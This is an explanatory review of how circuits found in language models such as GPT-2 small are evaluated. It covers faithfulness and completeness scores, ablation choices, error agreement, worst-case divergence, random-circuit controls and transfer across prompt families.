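# Testing discovered circuits by prediction on new prompts, targeted edits and practical tasks

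## What is a circuit, and what does its faithfulness score measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's parts produce its behaviour. Much of this research on language models involves finding circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To check the claim, they usually compute a faithfulness score by disabling everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance on the task remains. They tend to use prompts very similar to those in the discovery dataset, which is the set of prompts they used to find the circuit.

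### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores using two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it puts weights on the earlier positions and copies in a weighted mixture of their contents. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. Each component reads from the residual stream, a running sum of what all earlier components wrote, and adds its own output to it.

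That additivity lets researchers draw the model as a graph. Heads and MLP layers are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers in the field still usually study it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a finer graph, with single neurons inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 200 of them were enough for near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement.

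The most studied circuit in a language model handles a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

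Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went". At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first one while induction heads attend to "went", and both groups write the position of the earlier "John" into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the last word, "to", where it makes the name mover heads attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

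The two remaining groups of heads make the circuit harder to score. Negative name mover heads push down the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when they are wrong. Backup name mover heads do not normally move the right name to the output, but they start doing so when the regular name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

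### Ablation, patching and the search for edges

Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the vector it outputs, to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. This is crude because later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on one other prompt.

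The choice of reference prompts matters as much as the method. For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no correct answer. An average over these prompts carries no information about which name occurred twice, but it preserves what they have in common, including that a name should come next.

Activation patching uses the same replacement to measure importance. A researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, say with the second "John" changed to "Sally", and stores every activation. She then runs the original prompt, overwrites one node or edge with its stored value, recomputes everything downstream, and measures how much the logit difference changes. Exact measurement requires a separate run of the model for every edge, so most of the work on automatic discovery has gone into doing it less often or with less compute.

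Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works back from the output to the input, patching each incoming edge in turn. If the patch shifts the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. On a task of completing year ranges, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and human researchers had already identified all 68.

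Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced patching with an estimate of its effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean activations and multiplies it by the metric's gradient (its slope) at the clean activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the largest estimates. The estimates are rough, and on one task they correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27), but EAP still recovered the human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

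EAP is known to score some edges near zero even though fully replacing them would change the output a great deal, because the slope at a single point can be flat. Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), which averages the slope over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. Five points were enough in practice.

EAP and EAP-IG still score each edge as if the others stayed unchanged, but backup heads break that assumption. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching gives the backup name movers a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14), because the backups compensate when the name movers are patched. When they held downstream components at their normal values to prevent this compensation, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

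### The faithfulness score

Syed and colleagues judged a discovery method by its overlap with circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the behaviour, and they argued for measuring faithfulness directly. The normalised form of the score is now common:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

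Here m is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the circuit 2.7. Then F = (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the gap in logit difference between the empty circuit and the full model. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reach an F of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

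The score can be above 1 or below 0. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can score above 1 because its logit difference can be larger than the full model's. A circuit scores below 0 if it favours the wrong name more strongly than the empty circuit does. Older figures may not be comparable with this score. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting an empty-circuit baseline. Calculated their way, the score of the invented circuit described above would be 0.77 instead of 0.8.

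A circuit can score well and still omit components that the model uses. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough for the task, a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect score but has half the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing any set of its components from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike. There are too many sets to test them all, so they tested a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps in performance, but their strictest test, a greedy search for the worst sets, found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit they discovered, the best known in the field, is therefore incomplete by that test.

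Their comparison with a deliberately naive circuit is just as telling. This version lacked the backup and negative name movers, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. The 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. On faithfulness alone the poorer explanation would have won, and it took the completeness test, with random sets and whole head groups, to tell them apart. (The greedy search defeated both about equally.)

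Arora, Wu and colleagues use a simpler version of completeness that needs only one extra measurement. They ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and put the result into the formula for F. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If the invented model above still had a logit difference of 1.5 after its circuit was ablated, completeness would be (1.5 + 0.5) / 4.0 = 0.5, meaning that half of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

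Minimality tests for the opposite fault, a circuit that includes components that do nothing. For each component, there should be some set K of other components such that, once K is removed, removing the component as well has a noticeable effect. K is removed first because a redundant head may seem useless while another head that does the same job is still present. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by as little as 1% of its original value.

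### Scoring across sizes: the MIB benchmark

Faithfulness rises as a circuit grows, and the whole model scores 1 by definition, so a score is hard to interpret without the circuit's size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) partly to address this. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, a synthetic multiple-choice task and grade-school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each discovery method supplies circuits at fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size.

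Two numbers summarise the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of about 1. Mueller and colleagues wanted both measures because people had been using "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all the components that affect it, for better or worse.

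In the original results, EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later community competition. Averaging the scores of several discovery methods raised CPR on the same task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, while the strongest CMD results came from a team that discarded edges whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner because the ranking depended on the metric.

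*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard's secret test set, where the runner-up scored 1.95. The method trains on circuits of randomly varying size to learn a single ranking of components, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. A score of 5.6 is strange for a measure of similarity to the model, because an exact match gives about 1. These circuits must produce a logit difference several times the model's own over much of the range of sizes. The training objective rewards this because it maximises the logit difference, even beyond the full model's.

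The same paper acknowledges two flaws in CPR. The logit difference is unbounded, so a large overshoot at one size can hide a failure at another. The area also uses a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. For example, a random ordering scores about 0.25 only because F rises from 0 to 1 between half of the model and all of it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the overshoot by comparing their own discovery method with the released Matryoshka circuits on the public test set. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for their method and 1.0 for Matryoshka, whose higher CPR came mostly from exceeding the full model. They had a stake in the comparison, but CMD is the benchmark's own second metric. They also report that Matryoshka's average curve rises earlier, so its small circuits are good even though its scores are inflated. Circuits on MIB have become much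 better at producing the right answer, but which method ranks best still depends on the summary metric.

### The same circuit, several scores

Researchers also choose how to ablate, and that choice affects the score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then tested the same IOI circuit in different ways.

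Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, which alters what every later component receives. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges, so each replacement reached only one component, and the score rose substantially. With edge ablation and the word positions that the circuit specifies, the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every word position. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first. Scores for single prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average hid many prompts on which the circuit and the model behaved very differently.

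A toy case shows why no choice of ablation is neutral. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its true workings were known. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge looks dispensable under resample ablation, which replaces that information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Both results are correct because the two methods test slightly different things. For IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever leads the model to output a name at all, while mean ablation over name-filled prompts leaves that part in place. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task, and that "the best circuit for these prompts" has no meaning until someone specifies the ablation.

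*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) still found a spread two years later. The published 26 heads scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 under resample ablation, and 0.906 when the replacement constants were trained to disturb the model's output as little as possible. A faithfulness score depends on the circuit, the set of prompts and the ablation used.

### Tests further from the discovery dataset

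Better ablations would not change the prompts on which a circuit is tested. MIB's secret test set for IOI contains names and objects that the public data lacks, but the task is still IOI. Other tests move further from the discovery dataset by degrees. The nearest keeps the same kind of prompt and looks at the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit fails to reproduce most of them. Next come new prompt families, which pose the same task in other wording, at another length or on another subject. Failure prediction goes further and uses the mechanism to predict which inputs the model will get wrong. The remaining tests use the circuit for practical tasks. These include edits that change one behaviour and spare the rest, and unlearning that removes knowledge permanently. Audits are the furthest from the discovery dataset, and in them investigators look for hidden behaviour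 without knowing beforehand what it is.

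## Why is a high score on the discovery dataset not enough?

A faithfulness score is an average, and on a task like IOI the model answers nearly every prompt correctly. A circuit can therefore score well by answering correctly, even if it disagrees with the model on the few prompts the model gets wrong. It can also match the model on average but differ sharply from it on individual prompts, or score higher than another circuit that matches the model's answers more often. Researchers have found each of these problems on ordinary task prompts, without changing the wording or subject matter.

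### Matching the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit on only 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test set (0.884%). Those prompts are unusually informative because a circuit that explains the model should make the same errors on them, while a circuit that has captured only some way of solving the task will give the right name.

Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the two groups of prompts separately. For each prompt, they fixed a set of candidate answers (the two names, for IOI) and counted the candidate with the highest logit as the model's or circuit's answer. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives, so a different wrong answer counts as a miss.

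They tested the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues published, along with circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. Edge Pruning trains a gate on every edge and keeps the edges whose gates stay open.

| IOI circuit | Size | Correct agreement (mean ablation) | Error agreement (mean ablation) | Correct agreement (resample) | Error agreement (resample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
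| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits match 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Choosing randomly between the two candidate names would match about half of the errors. The published circuit matches 15.2%, so it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong, even though it is supposed to explain the model's behavior.

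The overall agreement rate barely reflects the circuit's failure to reproduce most of the model's errors. The published circuit matches the model on 99.5% of the 99,116 prompts that the model answers correctly (about 98,620) and on 15.2% of the 884 that it gets wrong (about 134). The total is 98,754 of 100,000, or 98.8%. If the circuit had matched none of the errors, agreement would still have been 98.6%. A one-line rule that always outputs the name occurring once would reach 99.1%, which is higher than the circuit's score, even though the rule contains no part of the model.

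Zhang and colleagues ran all three discovery methods with an objective based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective compared the circuit's output with the model's output, whether or not the model was right, so the gap did not come from rewarding right answers.

The rarity of errors also can't fully explain why circuits fail to preserve them. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions in the MIB benchmark, Gemma-2 2B got 430 of the 1,119 discovery prompts (38.4%) wrong. A circuit with 1% of the edges still preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors. On IOI, Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC with half of the total weight on errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At IOI's error rate, this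 lowers overall agreement from about 97.9% to 90.5%. A discovery dataset of 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

A better objection is that errors tend to have a small margin (the logit gap between the model's top two candidates), so any small disturbance can flip them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had almost the same margin. Controlling for margin hardly changed the result on IOI, where the published circuit still matched 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

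On the science questions, the closeness of the call often did matter. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, with 2% of the edges, correct agreement was 80.0% over all prompts but 46.7% on the paired ones, which is below the error agreement of 54.9%. That circuit was unreliable on close calls in general, and agreement looked worse on errors only because more of them were close. But Gemma kept a gap of 15 to 21 points on the easier science questions with 5–20% of the edges, so close calls don't explain every gap outside IOI either.

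The gap between how often a circuit reproduces the model's correct answers and how often it reproduces the model's errors can narrow because the circuit gets worse on the correct answers, so both rates are needed to interpret it. Another common test task is docstring completion, in which a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The model gets about 35% of these prompts wrong. For the circuit that human researchers found, the gap shrinks from 41 points under mean ablation to 8 under resample ablation, mostly because agreement on correct answers drops from 77.1% to 47.2%. An EAP-IG circuit on the same task reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation, so low agreement on errors is not inevitable.

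### Restoring the missing errors

Low error agreement might mean that the circuit lacks part of the mechanism, or that ablation has disturbed the parts it has. Zhang and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding heads back to the published IOI circuit. They treated each head at each word position as a separate item, which gave 3,574 possible additions. At every step they used a gradient estimate to shortlist additions, then measured those exactly, with a penalty if correct agreement fell by more than half a percentage point. The search ended with 63 additions.

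The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. The larger circuit matched 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the smaller circuit, but it matched only 98.93% of the model's correct answers, compared with 99.34%. It therefore matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

Any larger circuit is closer to the full model and might match more errors for that reason alone, so Zhang and colleagues also built random extensions with the same structure. These reached 17.3–41.3% error agreement, with a median of 29.3%. Size therefore explains some of the gain, but even the best random extension fell far short of 75.1%.

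Their other control tested whether the extra heads merely push the output towards the repeated name. Every error in IOI consists of choosing that name, so any such push will reproduce some errors. They added a constant to the repeated name's logit in the original circuit, tuned to lose as many correct answers as the extension did. This output bias reached only 20.4%, which rules out a general push towards the wrong name as the explanation. Another attempted repair, ablating with activations taken from error prompts, failed the same control. It raised error agreement, but a constant shift raised it at least as much.

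The additions also had an intelligible role. In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, the object being given plays no part. In the extended circuit, information about the object reaches the S-inhibition heads and alters the signal they send, which makes the name movers attend to the wrong name. Transplanting only that altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Zhang and colleagues also replaced what the added heads retrieved from the object's position with what they would have retrieved from the word "snack", which restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence runs through these heads.

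Five first-layer heads had a smaller effect. They change how the model represents the right name, which makes that name harder for the name movers to retrieve. Changing that representation alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

So the published account had the later steps roughly right but left out some of their inputs. The repaired circuit is not compact, with 89 head positions instead of 26, and it still misses a quarter of the errors. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

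Zhang and colleagues describe error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. A circuit made of the wrong components could make the same errors as the model, especially on IOI, where only one wrong choice is possible. The test also can't be used on tasks the model never fails. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out greater-than, the task of completing year ranges, because earlier work had found that GPT-2 small was correct every time.

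### Worst cases instead of averages

Circuits also fail in the opposite direction, giving wrong answers where the model is right. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by measuring the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on each prompt separately. It used resample ablation on a million pairs, each with a prompt and a corrupted prompt, and reported the highest percentiles and the maximum as well as the mean.

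When each prompt was paired with a corrupted one about the same place and object, the IOI circuit had a mean divergence of 0.59, a 99th percentile of 2.49 and a maximum of 8.83. If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.59 in the usual natural-log units would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 55%, and 8.83 would mean about 0.015%.

The prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and then "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", more than six logits ahead of its next choice. In all ten of the worst cases the paper lists for this pairing, the circuit repeated the giver's name and the model got the answer right.

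Necklaces and kisses came up so often among the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that romantic objects activate other parts of the model. This was a guess, since the dataset had only eight objects. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object influences the S-inhibition heads, which makes the guess more plausible, but they did not establish which property of the object matters.

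The paper's headline figures are much worse, with a mean of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. They come from pairing every prompt with every corrupted prompt, so the place and the object could differ as well as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that the published explanation of IOI does not depend on the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. That is fair as a test of the explanation, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. In docstring completion, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The clean prompt contained no such argument, but the circuit tended to answer "file" because the ablation had introduced it from the corrupted prompt. The results for matched pairs are a better guide to what the circuits lack.

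One circuit performed well. On greater-than prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any number above 94 is acceptable, the maximum divergence for matched pairs was 0.60, and the circuit's top answer was a valid year in all ten of the worst cases.

The strength of such a result depends on how many prompts the researchers sampled, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a formula for this. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. A low value therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, large divergences on more than about 1% of the prompts in that distribution, but it doesn't limit how large the divergence can be on the remaining 1%.

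### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the work on errors, examines how often the worse of two equal-sized circuits gets the higher score.

They used fourteen tasks, each with a reference circuit. Four references were circuits that people had found in pretrained models:

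- IOI, with 963 edges
- greater-than, with 235 edges
- docstring completion, with 24 edges
- acronym completion, with 8 heads

The other ten, with 72 to 587 edges, came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose makers specified the circuit in advance. On each task, every candidate had to be the same size as the reference.

Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts and behaviour on another 100. The behaviour score was the share of prompts on which the circuit, under resample ablation, gave the same answer as the model, even when that answer was wrong. For greater-than, they counted valid years instead. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the more faithful circuit has the worse behaviour score.

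EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, another method that learns which edges to keep, were each run with 30 random seeds on each task, producing 1,680 circuits. On the four pretrained-model tasks, with resample ablation used for faithfulness too, the misranking rate for pairs of circuits from the same method was 13.2% for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. On the InterpBench tasks, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. Picking at random would misrank about half of all pairs, or fewer where there are ties, so the score is informative but unreliable for choosing between similar candidates. Scoring by logit difference or probability difference did not help, as these measures misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the pretrained-model pairs, close to the 18.0% for KL divergence.

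Most of these mistakes made little difference. Among misranked pairs from the pretrained-model tasks under resample ablation, the worse circuit agreed with the model about 1 to 2 percentage points less often than the better one. With 100 test prompts, that is a difference of one or two prompts, and sampling noise probably accounts for part of it.

Larger losses occurred in a separate experiment that used no discovery method. Geng and colleagues swapped components in and out of the reference circuits and compared the results. On the pretrained-model tasks, they found 2,879 misranked pairs under resample ablation, and in 333 of them the worse circuit lost at least five points.

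The rates were higher when they calculated faithfulness with other ablations. For the discovered circuits in pretrained models, they rose to 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Part of that increase must come from a mismatch, because they always measured behaviour with resampling. Still, some zero-ablation results are startling. On one InterpBench task, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 71.7% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered version, even though it agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

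Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. One circuit may score higher than another because it works better with the signals that ablation substitutes, even if it is no closer to what the model does. They took 100 pairs whose misranking persisted on both sets of prompts and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases the better circuit then scored higher, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so a reversal was not very hard to find, but they counted it only if the same restoration also worked on separate prompts.

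This supports their diagnosis but doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself. Their measure of behaviour is also limited, because a circuit can give the model's answers through a different mechanism. The circuit that the study identifies as behaving more like the model may therefore not have the right mechanism. Even so, a small lead in faithfulness is weak evidence that one circuit explains the model better.

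### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 0.9 means little unless circuits without the mechanism rarely reach it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using a set of statistical tests. They tested the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, an induction circuit that continues repeated text, and two circuits in Tracr models, whose circuits are known because the models are compiled from programs.

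Their sufficiency test compares a candidate circuit with matched random circuits. They built each random circuit by sampling paths from the model's input to its output until it had a chosen number of edges, then counted how often the candidate was more faithful. The candidate passed if they could conclude with 95% confidence that it was more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With a sample of 100 random circuits, it had to beat at least 96.

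The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when compared with random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness is not just a by-product of size. Passing this comparison is easier than it sounds, because even a very large random circuit can lack an important edge. Shi and colleagues found that random circuits tended to become as faithful as the candidate circuit at about the sizes where they began to contain all of it.

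Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal one:

- **Equivalence.** If the circuit performs like the model, each should outperform the other on about half of the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. A failure means that one of them is systematically better at the task.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does. A failure means that relevant information remains outside the circuit.
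- **Minimality.** Wang and colleagues had checked for superfluous heads, and this test checks for superfluous edges. Removing an edge should change the circuit's performance more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without losing faithfulness. The greater-than circuit did best in the worst-case test despite its surplus edges. That test detects behaviour that a circuit fails to reproduce, and surplus edges need not cause such failures.

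Each of the three strict tests starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and checks for evidence against it. With a small enough sample, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. But for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. By this measure, a small part of the model can appear more important than the whole. They concluded that damage on removal is not enough on its own to judge a circuit.

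### Comparison with randomised networks

Comparing a circuit with random circuits does not rule out that the discovery method is flexible enough to extract a fairly high-scoring circuit from any network, including one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test for this. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many it made, so some regions appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

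The equivalent for a neural network is to keep the architecture, randomise the weights and run the entire discovery procedure again. The researcher computes the same measure of fit, T, for the trained network and for B randomised ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 randomised networks did as well as the trained one, p would be (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05. The same formula works with milder randomisation, which tests narrower claims. Resetting one block of layers shows whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained model shows whether it depends on the later stages of training.

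The paper's own experiments concern probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Much of the information the probes used was apparently available without any learned computation.

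For its evidence on circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* relies on earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched toy models and found many incompatible explanations, some of them in random networks. These results are a reason to run the control on language-model circuits, but they do not show how a circuit such as the one for IOI would fare.

Applying the test to circuits also requires care in choosing the measure of fit. A random network cannot do the task, so its logit difference will be about the same as the empty circuit's. The usual faithfulness score divides by the gap between these two values, which will be close to zero, so the score will be erratic. Comparing outputs directly, for example with KL divergence, avoids the division, but a random network's outputs may change so little between prompts that they are easy to match.

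Passing this test rules out one explanation of a circuit's score, that the architecture and the flexibility of the search would produce an equally good fit in an untrained model. Two incompatible circuits could still both pass, and so could a circuit that merges two mechanisms the model uses on different kinds of prompt.

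## Does a circuit still hold on new prompt families?

A circuit that merges two mechanisms can score well as long as the test prompts have the same mixture as the discovery dataset. Separating the prompts into families can reveal the merger. In a transfer test, researchers pose the same task in several prompt families, find a circuit on each family and score it on the others. If the model solves the task the same way throughout, a circuit found on one family should also explain the model's behaviour on the others.

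### The transfer test

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 prompt families from four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists which box each object is in ("the key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In sequence completion, the model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt.

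The families of a task vary in syntax, complexity or domain. For IOI, a syntax change can swap the order of the names, a complexity change can add a third person, and a domain change replaces "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". Rai and colleagues compared only families that differed in exactly one of these respects, so they could trace a failure to that change.

For each family, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's edges as the circuit, and set aside another 200 prompts for testing. Let f(i, j) be the faithfulness score on family j of the circuit found on family i. The shortfall when circuit i moves to family j is

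Δ(i→j) = f(j, j) − f(i, j)

The benchmark for a circuit transferred to family j is the circuit found on j itself, so the transferred circuit is not penalized when every circuit scores badly on j.

Chance will cause some shortfalls, because 200 prompts are a small sample. Rai and colleagues therefore drew two random samples, with replacement, from a family's test prompts and scored the family's own circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores as the family's noise floor. Transfer from family i to family j fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of their two noise floors. The median floor was 0.056.

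They applied the test to 136 pairs of families in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model performed poorly.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

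Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. This result mostly reflects entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In sequence completion, transfer never fails.

One of the largest shortfalls comes from changing which box the prompt asks about. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the eighth box scores 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit found on questions about the first box scores only 0.27 on the same eighth-box questions. The first-box circuit does work on the kind of question it was found on, where it scores 0.80.

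A one-way failure like this has at least two possible explanations. The two mechanisms may overlap only partly, or one prompt family may require everything the other does and more. The second explanation seems to fit IOI in Llama. The circuit found on three-person prompts scores 0.98 on both two-person and three-person prompts, but the circuit found on two-person prompts scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts.

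Rai and colleagues treat the seven two-way failures as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. The most convincing three come from changing names to letters in IOI, which causes failures in both directions in all three models. The other four are one IOI pair in Llama, between three-person prompts and prompts with a filler sentence, and three entity-binding pairs that all involve the eighth box.

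Some of the seven are marginal. In Qwen, the eighth-box circuit scores 0.92 on fourth-box questions and the native circuit scores 0.98, a gap barely above the noise floor of 0.053. When two circuits differ only slightly in faithfulness, the worse one often scores higher, so this gap is weak evidence of a second mechanism.

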